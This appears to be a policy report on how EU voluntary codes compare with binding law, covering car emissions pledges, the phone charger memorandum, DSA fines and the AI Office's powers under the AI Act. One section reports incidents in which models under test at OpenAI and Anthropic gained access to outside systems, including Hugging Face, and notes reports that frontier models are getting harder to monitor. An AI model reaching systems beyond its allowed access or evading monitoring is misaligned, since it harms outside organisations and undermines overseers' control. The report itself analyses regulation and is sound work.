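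A standard could also protect a company's own judgment about risk. The AI Act's high-risk requirements are deliberately open-ended and leave the provider to judge the level of risk, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. The Code similarly lets a developer decide which systemic risks are acceptable. If a standard copied that approach, a developer could set a lenient limit, document it carefully and receive a presumption of conformity. To prevent this, the standard's drafters would have to agree on limits that the Code's experts left open, or the Commission would have to exclude that part of the standard from the presumption, as it did with optional passwords.

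The Commission could request standards for the more settled parts of the Code and keep the Code for the rest, because the presumption of conformity covers only the duties that a standard addresses. Cybersecurity is the most obvious candidate, since the Code's measures on it are already specific, and the format of incident reports would be another. Tests for loss of control are a poor candidate for now, because researchers are still working out how to do them and a presumption could protect companies that keep using a method after it has stopped working.

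## When voluntary commitments fail and binding law replaces them

When companies break a free-standing pledge, legislators still have to write the law, whereas a late standard delays a law they have already passed. Codes are often said to work only if companies believe such a law is coming. This is hard to test for most codes, because companies promise effort rather than results. It is easier to test for the 1998 agreement in which carmakers promised a specific level of emissions, and the 2009 memorandum in which phone makers promised compatible chargers.

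### The carmakers miss their target

The Commission's 1995 strategy for cutting carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from cars combined voluntary commitments with consumer information and taxes that favoured efficient cars. In March 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% less than the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. ACEA also accepted an interim target of 165 to 170 grams by 2003. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

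The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives the averages for each association, in grams per kilometre:

| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA | All new cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 170.4 | 180.9 | 185.5 | 172.2 |
| 2001 | 168.2 | 177.9 | 186.8 | 169.7 |
| 2002 | 165.6 | 174.9 | 184.7 | 167.2 |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 173.3 | 180.0 | 165.5 |
| 2004 | 161.8 | 170.9 | 168.7 | 163.4 |
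| 2005 | 161.1 | 167.4 | 167.8 | 162.4 |
| 2006 | 160.8 | 162.5 | 165.5 | 161.3 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | 160.6 | 162.2 | 158.7 |
| 2008 | 153.4 | 154.7 | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| 2009 | 146.2 | 143.6 | 142.8 | 145.7 |

ACEA missed its target by about 13 grams. JAMA and KAMA came within four grams of theirs a year later, but by then the Commission had stopped monitoring. A regulation had replaced the pledges, so the European Commission (2009) said no monitoring was "needed anymore".

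ACEA beat its interim target in 2003, which made the agreement look more successful than it was. Its average emissions had fallen by about 2.8 grams per kilometre a year since 1995, but they now needed to fall by 4.7 grams a year to reach 140 by 2008. They fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006. Cars were also becoming heavier and more powerful, which offset part of the savings from better engines. Average engine power rose from 77 to 84 kilowatts between 2002 and 2007.

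Emissions fell much faster once a law was close. The Commission proposed binding limits in 2007, and the EU adopted them in April 2009. ACEA's average fell by 11.9 grams in the two years to 2009, almost as much as in the previous seven years.

The law probably deserves some of the credit. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment says carmakers released fuel-saving models in 2008 partly because regulation was coming. It also mentions record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The Commission thought the financial crisis and scrappage schemes, which paid people to replace old cars, had led buyers to choose smaller models in 2009. The timing supports the claim about threats, but nobody can say how many of the 11.9 grams were due to the law.

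Carmakers had also faced a threat of legislation in 1998, which was enough to get them to make the promise but not to keep it.

### Why no single carmaker had to keep the promise

ACEA's target applied to the average emissions of all its members' cars, and no company had its own target. Suppose an association has ten members with equal sales, and one of them spends heavily to cut its cars' emissions by 20 grams. The association's average falls by only two grams, and the company shares the credit with nine competitors despite paying the whole cost. If the association misses its target, the company is still subject to the resulting law. Each member therefore does better by leaving the cuts to the others, which economists call free-riding.

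Secrecy made free-riding easier. The industry refused to publish each manufacturer's progress, according to T&E's *So big cars can be more fuel-efficient too!*, so the campaign group began publishing its own rankings in 2006. Manufacturers differed widely. In 2009, Fiat's new cars averaged 130.1 grams of CO2 per kilometre and Daimler's averaged 166.8. Daimler sold bigger cars, which excuses some of the difference, but the agreement did not specify how much.

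The 2009 regulation limited average emissions from all new cars to 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009) and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Based on the cars they sold in 2009, Fiat's target would have been 119 grams and Daimler's 135. A manufacturer that exceeds its target pays a penalty for every excess gram on every car it sells, so it can no longer rely on its competitors to cut emissions.

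Some evidence suggests that individual targets changed companies' behaviour even before the targets took effect. In 2008 BMW cut the average CO2 emissions of its new cars by 10% and Mazda by 8.2%, while nine of the 14 largest producers managed 4% or less, according to Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008*. Companies furthest from their targets generally made the most progress. This is consistent with each company preparing for its own target, but the companies with the highest emissions may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

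The official average fell below 130 grams before the limit applied in full in 2015, but some of this improvement appeared only in the laboratory. Fines gave carmakers a strong reason to meet the limit on the regulation's standard test, and they did so partly by getting better at designing cars to do well on it. The gap between test results and emissions on the road widened, and the EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017.

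### The common phone charger

Before 2009 most mobile phones worked only with their own manufacturer's chargers, and more than 30 types of charger were on the market, according to RPA's *Common charger 2.0* (2019). EUbusiness' *EU harmonisation of mobile phone chargers* (2009) reported that the Commission asked the industry for a voluntary commitment "so as to avoid legislation". In June 2009, Apple, Nokia, Samsung and other manufacturers signed a memorandum that made Micro-USB the common connector. A phone without a Micro-USB port could still comply if a compatible adaptor was available.

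According to Innocenti and Peitz's history of the common charger, Günther Verheugen, then a vice-president of the Commission, was "very pleased" that the industry had found a solution through self-regulation. Most manufacturers did move to the same connector. Nine years later, DigitalEurope's *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018) called the first memorandum "highly effective" and said that the number of charging solutions had declined substantially. The manufacturers who signed the 2018 memorandum had an interest in saying this, because they were trying to avoid a law.

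Unlike the carmakers, who broke a clear promise, Apple complied with its commitment. That commitment was weak because the adaptor clause allowed Apple to keep its own connector. The threat of legislation had no visible effect on Apple's choice for more than a decade.

In March 2018 the industry proposed another voluntary memorandum. The Commission found it unsatisfactory and out of line with the EU's harmonisation aims, according to European Sources Online, and began to study the case for a law. On 23 November 2022 the EU adopted a directive that requires a USB-C port on phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other devices from 28 December 2024 (European Parliament, 2022). Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C in 2023, after the EU had adopted the law but more than a year before it applied.

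The memorandum solved most of the problem quickly but left the hardest part to legislators. It probably worked better than the car agreement because companies benefit from sharing a connector. Once most phones use the same charger, a small manufacturer gains by using it too, whereas cutting a car's emissions costs money whether or not competitors do the same. Apple was an exception because it sold enough phones to support its own connector.

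Waiting to legislate also had an advantage. A law passed in 2009, before USB-C existed, would probably have required Micro-USB, which is slower and can be plugged in only one way round. Manufacturers would then have needed legislators' permission to adopt USB-C.

### A target that platforms met before the law

Of the codes covered here, the hate speech code came closest to meeting its aim without EU legislation, because platforms were comfortably beating its 24-hour review target before the EU adopted the DSA. But the target was low and Germany already had its own law, so this is weak evidence that a code can succeed without the threat of legislation.

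### From disinformation pledge to DSA benchmark

The disinformation code had no comparable target, so nobody could show that platforms had missed one. The European Commission says it assessed the first version and published guidance in May 2021 on how to fix the code's shortcomings. Signatories presented a stronger text in June 2022, and the EU adopted the DSA that October. Two years later the signatories asked for their code to become part of the DSA system, Hermanns reports. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, approved the request on 13 February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July.

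The car and charger laws replaced voluntary commitments, but the DSA left the disinformation code in place, which now serves as a "benchmark" for the duty to reduce systemic risks. The DSA does not explain what a platform must do about disinformation. The code instead provides specific measures and indicators, as Stanislav Matejka of the European Platform of Regulatory Authorities told Jahangir (2025) for *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

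Suppose Meta ended its fact-checking programme in Europe and relied on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The Commission could not fine Meta just for abandoning a voluntary commitment. It could open a case under the DSA, point out that the code treats fact-checking as a reasonable way to reduce the risk, and ask what Meta does instead. Stephan Mündges of the European fact-checkers' network says Meta would then have to show that its notes work. Convincing evidence would give Meta a good defence, but even without it the Commission would still have to prove that Meta had broken its legal duty to reduce the risk. Mündges expects a company that never signed the code to face the same question.

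The code's role as a benchmark became less clear in January 2025, when the large platforms dropped many of its measures. The Commission could judge a platform against the whole code or only against the commitments it kept. The first approach would give platforms little reason to drop measures, but a platform could object that it was being held to promises it did not make. The second would reward the platforms that promised least. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation told Jahangir that the code would not be a sufficient benchmark for judging companies' commitment to tackling disinformation.

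Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab criticised the whole sequence as an eight-year cycle in which officials introduce a framework, assess it, adapt it and then design a supposedly better one. The cycle ends only if the Commission uses the benchmark in a case.

### What the DSA has produced so far

As Peers explains, a DSA case normally moves from requests for information to formal proceedings, then to preliminary findings and a final decision. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding, much like a settlement.

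The European Commission keeps a public log of these steps. The main decisions, including one from 30 November 2026, are:

| Company | Proceedings opened | Result | Subject | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | TikTok Lite app | 3.5 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | Complaints, advertising, trader checks and data access | 15 months |
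| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Transparency | 23.5 months |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | Advertising transparency | 21.5 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Assessing the risk of illegal products | 19 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | 28 months |
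| Meta | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | Reporting illegal content and challenging moderation | 31 months |

The fastest case was about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission announced on the day it opened proceedings that it intended to impose interim measures during the investigation. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. This fits the pattern in the car case that companies respond faster when a threat is imminent and concerns them individually.

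The Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The fine was for a misleading "blue checkmark" for paying users, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The duties X broke are fairly specific, so the Commission did not have to decide how much disinformation is too much.

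The fines on Temu and AliExpress concerned the broader duty to deal with systemic risks, and the Commission relied partly on its own evidence. In the Temu case, an independent organisation bought products on the site for testing. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping.

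PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that AliExpress had assessed its moderation with a single numerical indicator, which did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared on the site or came back after removal. The Commission's tests found many illegal products still in circulation. The Commission treated the novelty of the DSA as a mitigating circumstance, which should carry less weight in later cases.

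AliExpress has reportedly said that it will appeal because the fine did not reflect its improvements and voluntary commitments (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026). Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the Commission had found that the commitments lacked measurable targets and external verification.

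A fine does not immediately change what a platform does. X had to submit a plan for correcting its breaches, and the Board concluded on 15 June 2026 that the plan was insufficient, largely because of weak audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after X clarified it. This was two years and seven months after the case began, and X still had to make the changes. The Commission accepted Temu's plan in October 2026, five months after Temu was fined.

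Other cases are moving slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it issued preliminary findings that the company had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Earlier in 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok and several pornography sites, and opened cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com.

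National authorities, which supervise smaller platforms, may be slower still. PPC Land reports that Germany's authority opened proceedings on 1.3% of complaints in its first full year and issued no fines.

### No fine for breaking a code

None of the three fines was based on a breach of a code, partly because of what the cases were about. Temu and AliExpress sold illegal products, which the hate speech and disinformation codes do not cover. X had left the disinformation code in 2023 and was fined for breaching duties written directly into the DSA. The disinformation code became a benchmark only in July 2025, after the Commission had opened all three cases.

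The proceedings that the Commission opened against TikTok in December 2024, after the Romanian elections, are closer to the code's subject. They had not led to a fine by early November 2026. Even in that case, the Commission has good reasons to rely mainly on the wording of the DSA. A company that appeals can dispute what a voluntary commitment means and whether breaking it matters. A fine that relied heavily on a broken commitment might also lead other signatories to withdraw.

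Binding commitments avoid the first problem. When the European Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments in June 2025, it explained in *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* that any breach "would immediately result in a breach of the DSA" and could lead to a fine. A platform that broke the same promise in a code could still argue that it had met its legal duty another way. A monitoring trustee also reports on whether AliExpress keeps its commitments.

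### How long the law took

The table shows the time from the original promise to the adoption of the binding law, and from adoption to the first sanction or the earliest date one was possible. For the two platform codes, the binding law is the DSA.

| Case | Promise | Binding law | Years from promise to law | Years from law to first sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | March 1998 | April 2009 | 11 | At least 2.7; limits applied from 2012 |
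| Phone chargers | June 2009 | November 2022 | 13.5 | At least 2; rule applied from December 2024 |
| Hate speech | May 2016 | October 2022 | 6.5 | 3 to the first DSA fine; none for hate speech |
| Disinformation | September 2018 | October 2022 | 4 | 3 to the first DSA fine; none for disinformation |

During the two longest delays, officials spent most of the time waiting to see whether the pledge would work, or negotiating another one. The EU needed less than two years to turn the car proposal into law, and about a year for the charger directive. T&E writes that carmakers' failure was "already quite clear" by 2006, eight years after they made the promise.

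Not all of that time was necessarily lost, because the EU might not have been able to pass a car emissions law in 1998. But a pledge gives opponents of a law a respectable reason to wait, and ACEA's apparent success in meeting a lenient interim target in 2003 prolonged the wait. Steady progress towards 140 grams would have required an average of about 158 by 2003. Measured against that target, ACEA's actual average of 163.7 would have revealed the problem five years before the deadline.

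## The AI Office's powers and its first months of enforcement

Carmakers and phone makers made voluntary promises years before the EU had a law to enforce. For advanced AI, the EU passed the law first, but for a year nobody had the power to enforce companies' duties under it. The AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026. By early December, it had demanded information from dozens of companies, but there was no public sign that it had formally evaluated a model, ordered a company to change one or fined anyone.

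### From dialogue to market restriction

The Commission formally holds most of the powers, and the AI Office uses them on its behalf. Each step has its own conditions:

| Step | Legal basis | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Informal; Articles 91 to 93 also mention a "structured dialogue" | None |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Needed to assess compliance |
| Model evaluation | Article 92 | Information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
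| Required measures | Article 93 | Depends on the duty |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | Article 101 | Company acted intentionally or negligently |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office has held them since August 2025 and planned, if anything, to intensify them once its formal powers began. A dialogue lets a company correct a fault quickly and helps officials learn how its systems work. But it leaves less of a public trace than later enforcement steps, so outsiders can't tell whether the company changed anything or officials accepted its explanation.

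Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel that advises the Commission can also prompt a request.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the member states' AI Board. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, lets officials demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and any level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off the logs that would record their tests, so that it can't study the questions. Officials are therefore in a much stronger position than external evaluators under the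 Code, who have to rely on whatever access the developer considers adequate.

The Commission can order safety improvements less easily than other changes. Article 93 lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To order better safeguards, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It could therefore tell a company to fix its copyright policy after reviewing documents, but would have to examine the model before ordering stronger protection against cyberattacks.

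Article 93 sets fewer explicit conditions for the most drastic measure, asking a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may do this wherever it is necessary and appropriate, and the Act does not require an evaluation first. However, a court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting that a recall was proportionate.

The July regulation also allows interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. To impose them, the Commission needs a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A company might challenge this power because the AI Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and blocking a release arguably goes beyond both. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets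 it restrict a model.

A company can avoid some of these steps by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission makes them binding, it can declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the company then breaks these commitments, the Commission can reopen closed fining proceedings.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking Article 55 without first evaluating the model or requesting measures. In practice, it would usually need information from the company to prove the case.

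### How the Commission sets a fine

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. News reports often mention only the percentage, which is misleading for small developers. A company with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The 3% cap is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

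The same maximum fine applies to refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure or giving misleading answers, so a company can't limit its liability by refusing to cooperate.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should lower or raise the fine. Signatories were told to expect leniency, and it would be reasonable to reduce the fine of a company that kept its commitments but still broke the law. A broken commitment could raise the fine, because a company that promised in writing to use outside evaluators and then used none would find it hard to deny negligence.

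Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

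Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. They replace their leading models so often that this delay probably covers few of the most capable ones.

### August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

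Two days later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, explained the requests in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

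It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had not answered informal questions, so the dialogues had evidently not been enough in those cases. According to Euractiv, if a company also ignores the formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

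The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company shortened its tests. However, it does not give employees in the United States the legal protection that was missing from the final Code.

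The next requests followed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to outside organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Herbosch notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to both the AI Office and the public.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Also on 14 October, Virkkunen spoke in Dublin about requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, without naming any companies. These topics are largely the same as in August, so the speech alone does not show that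 the office had sent new requests.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the incidents, because monitoring is one of the main ways a company can notice that a model is doing something it shouldn't.

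Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not announced any proceedings when Stanciuc's article appeared on 6 December.

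If the AI Office opens proceedings on this schedule, it will have done so about five months after gaining its powers. That would be a fast start compared with the DSA, under which the first fine came three years after the EU adopted the law. But opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and most of the delay in DSA cases came after proceedings had opened.

There is also little public evidence that the requests have changed how companies behave. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tightened their testing after the incidents, but they had strong reasons to do so anyway. If the Commission published their replies without confidential details, these could show whether the AI Office's questions led to further changes.

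Uuk reports that three campaign and research groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have sent EU leaders an open letter, also signed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal of models from the market, and fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as how much computation they used and how their models scored on tests. Building this capacity seems more urgent, since the Commission can hardly justify a fine or recall if it cannot check the underlying facts.

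### Whether the Act covers models under test

The incidents occurred during tests, and the AI Act excludes some research and testing. If these tests fall outside the Act, the AI Office may have no case, however serious the incidents were.

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes AI systems and models that a company builds and deploys only for "scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.

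The first exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic much, because they generally develop models to sell. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, compares the exclusion with the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research, done on a small scale and in controlled conditions, from research aimed at products. By analogy, the exclusion could cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that a company uses to improve its next product. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledges that scale is an imperfect test, because some purely scientific projects, such as CERN's particle accelerator, are enormous.

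Article 2(8) is a much stronger defence. Since October, lawyers have put forward a narrow reading of the Act, under which it doesn't yet apply to internal tests because the model being tested has not reached the market. The Act's preamble supports this reading by extending the Article 2(8) exclusion to product-oriented research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports it, because it excludes pre-release research models.

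The broad reading starts from Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Development mostly happens before release, so including it would have little effect if the Act ignored everything a company did before then. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be checking whether a company that sells advanced models had properly assessed the risks of making them, not regulating the test itself.

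A second argument for the broad reading depends on how the company used the model. The preamble treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use in the EU. Pistillo argues that this covers many models that companies use only internally. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased version of Heron to write code. The Act could then apply to Heron, even if Larkfield never sells it. But Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts the period before any deployment, internal or external, so a model that had only been tested would still fall outside the Act. The argument would also be harder to apply if only staff in California used the model.

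Release dates also matter, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, it could not easily rely on Article 2(8).

The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the model reached another organisation's systems. That argument seems weak, because the phrase more naturally describes trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

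The Code is clearer than the Act, but it can't settle the question. Signatories promise to manage systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Officially, however, the Code adds no obligations to the Act, so the Commission would contradict itself if it used the Code to extend the law to an activity the Act excludes.

No court has decided between the two readings. The broad reading seems stronger if the company sold the model in the EU before or after the test, since otherwise the Act's reference to development would mean very little. For an experimental model that no one outside the company used, the narrow reading seems stronger. The companies' replies may contain the facts needed to tell which reading fits the summer incidents.

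There are also policy arguments on both sides. A developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, and the summer incidents show that such models can harm outsiders before release. But if every accident in a test could lead to a fine, companies might run demanding tests less often or disclose fewer accidents. One compromise would be to penalise poor containment and late reporting, but not the discovery that a model can do something dangerous.

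The Hugging Face incident happened in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct, even though the safety duties already applied. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that a fault in the company's risk assessment or security continued after that date.

### Staff and the October draft rules

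The AI Office would need people with rare technical skills to prove such a case. Its model evaluation unit, which would check a company's claims about what its model can do, has 36 people. Stan's headline refers to a "36-person enforcement team", but other parts of the AI Office, which the figure leaves out, handle work such as regulation and compliance.

About 33 models were above the Act's computing threshold in 2025, so the unit has roughly one person per model. This comparison is crude because only a few of those models need close attention and several may be versions of the same one. But a thorough evaluation could occupy several specialists for the 20 business days of testing that the Code suggests for most evaluations. The unit could probably examine a few models closely each year and would have to rely on company documents for the others.

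The Commission can appoint outside experts to add to its capacity. The July regulation lets it keep a standing list and choose from it without a new selection procedure, which would save time after an incident. When appointing an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could rule out some of the best-qualified people, who gained their experience by testing models for those companies. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

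In October the Commission published another set of draft procedural rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the draft concerns AI systems, meaning the products people use, rather than models. It covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within the largest platforms and search engines. The draft sets out who may see the evidence in a case and how long the Commission has to impose a fine. Consultation ended on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

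The July regulation already governs cases about models. If a company such as OpenAI, which makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, failed to assess the model's systemic risks, the July rules would apply. The October rules, once the Commission adopts them, would apply if the chatbot breached the Act's rules for AI systems.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act also let the Commission impose daily penalties of up to 5% on makers of AI systems, Rijo reports. For makers of models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it describes how to set an amount, but expressly gives the Commission only the power to impose fines. A company that delayed fixing a dangerous model could therefore face less financial pressure than one that delayed fixing a chatbot.

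### When breaking the rules would pay

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how large the fine is, how likely the company is to have to pay it, and how much the company gains by breaking the rules. A simple example with invented figures shows how these factors interact.

Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, or about €1.67 billion a month. Testing Heron properly would delay its release by a month and cost the company 5% of that month's revenue, about €83 million. If Larkfield skips the tests, the Commission can fine it at most €600 million.

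If Larkfield cares only about money, it will compare the €83 million with the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Skipping the tests is cheaper if that probability is below 83 divided by 600, or about 14%.

The result does not depend on Larkfield's size, provided its turnover is above €500 million. Both the cost of the delay and the maximum fine rise in proportion to turnover, so a company ten times larger would face the same 14%. The cost of delay as a share of revenue matters much more. If waiting a month cost 10% of monthly revenue, perhaps because a competitor was about to release a similar model, the probability of a fine would have to exceed 28%. If waiting cost 36% of monthly revenue, even being certain to receive the maximum fine would only cancel out the gain from not waiting.

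The Commission may also choose a fine far below the maximum. If Larkfield expected to pay €120 million, the amount of the first DSA fine, the probability would have to exceed 69% to deter it. A fine below €83 million would not deter it at any probability.

Market restriction changes the sum considerably. Suppose Larkfield earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, about €417 million a month, and the Commission takes Heron off the EU market for three months. The loss depends on whether customers switch to Larkfield's older models or leave altogether:

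| Sanction | Cost to Larkfield | Probability needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of €120 million | €120 million | 69% |
| Three-month restriction; 20% of EU revenue lost | €250 million | 33% |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | 14% |
| Three-month restriction; all EU revenue lost | €1.25 billion | 7% |
| Maximum fine and loss of all EU revenue for three months | €1.85 billion | 5% |

A restriction is therefore not always a stronger deterrent than a fine. If most customers accept an older model for a few months, the maximum fine costs the company more than the restriction. But the loss from a restriction has no cap, and it grows until the company corrects the fault.

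A restriction can also take effect much sooner. The Commission could use an interim measure to block Heron's release until Larkfield had finished the tests. Larkfield would then gain nothing in the EU by skipping them. But it would still save about €62 million by releasing Heron on time elsewhere, assuming the cost of delay is spread across markets in proportion to revenue.

These sums leave out several reasons to test. An accident could lead to lawsuits or drive away customers, and Larkfield's staff would not want to hurt anyone. The sums also assume that Larkfield knows the probability of being punished. No company has been fined under Article 101 so far, so companies have to guess it, and some may be more cautious than the figures suggest.

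Larkfield will be sanctioned only if the AI Office discovers that it skipped the tests, proves that this broke the Act and decides to impose the sanction, and the decision survives in court. If each of these four steps had a 60% chance, the overall probability would be only about 13%, slightly too low for even the maximum fine to deter Larkfield. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would increase the overall probability to about 19%. More evaluators or a well-used whistleblower channel could therefore make the fines more effective without any change to the law.

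The Commission may be more reluctant to restrict a model than to impose a fine, because European businesses that had built products on Heron would lose access too. Blocking a model before release would cause them less disruption than withdrawing one they already use. If anyone could download the model's weights, only a block before release would work.

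## How far the earlier record applies to frontier AI

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so a company estimating the probability of a fine has to look at how the EU enforced other rules. How useful that record is depends on which earlier case most resembles the AI Code.

### The closest precedent

The table compares the main cases on six features that could affect how well a code works. The last column counts only clear matches with the AI Code, excluding "partly" and "often".

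| Case | Binding duty underneath | Companies that matter | Supervision | Measurable outcome | Visible harm | Speed of change | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Code | Yes | Few | Commission | No | Rarely | Fast | – |
| Disinformation code under the DSA | Yes | Few | Commission | No | Partly | Fast | 5 |
| Disinformation code before the DSA | No | Few | Commission | No | Partly | Fast | 4 |
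| Hate speech code under the DSA | Yes | Few | Commission | Partly | Yes | Fast | 4 |
| Car CO2 agreement | No | Few | Commission | Yes | Rarely | Slow | 3 |
| Data protection codes | Yes | Many | National authorities | No | Rarely | Varies | 3 |
| Phone charger memorandum | No | Few | Commission | Yes | Yes | Moderate | 2 |
| Harmonised product standards | Yes | Many | National authorities | Often | Often | Mostly slow | 1 |

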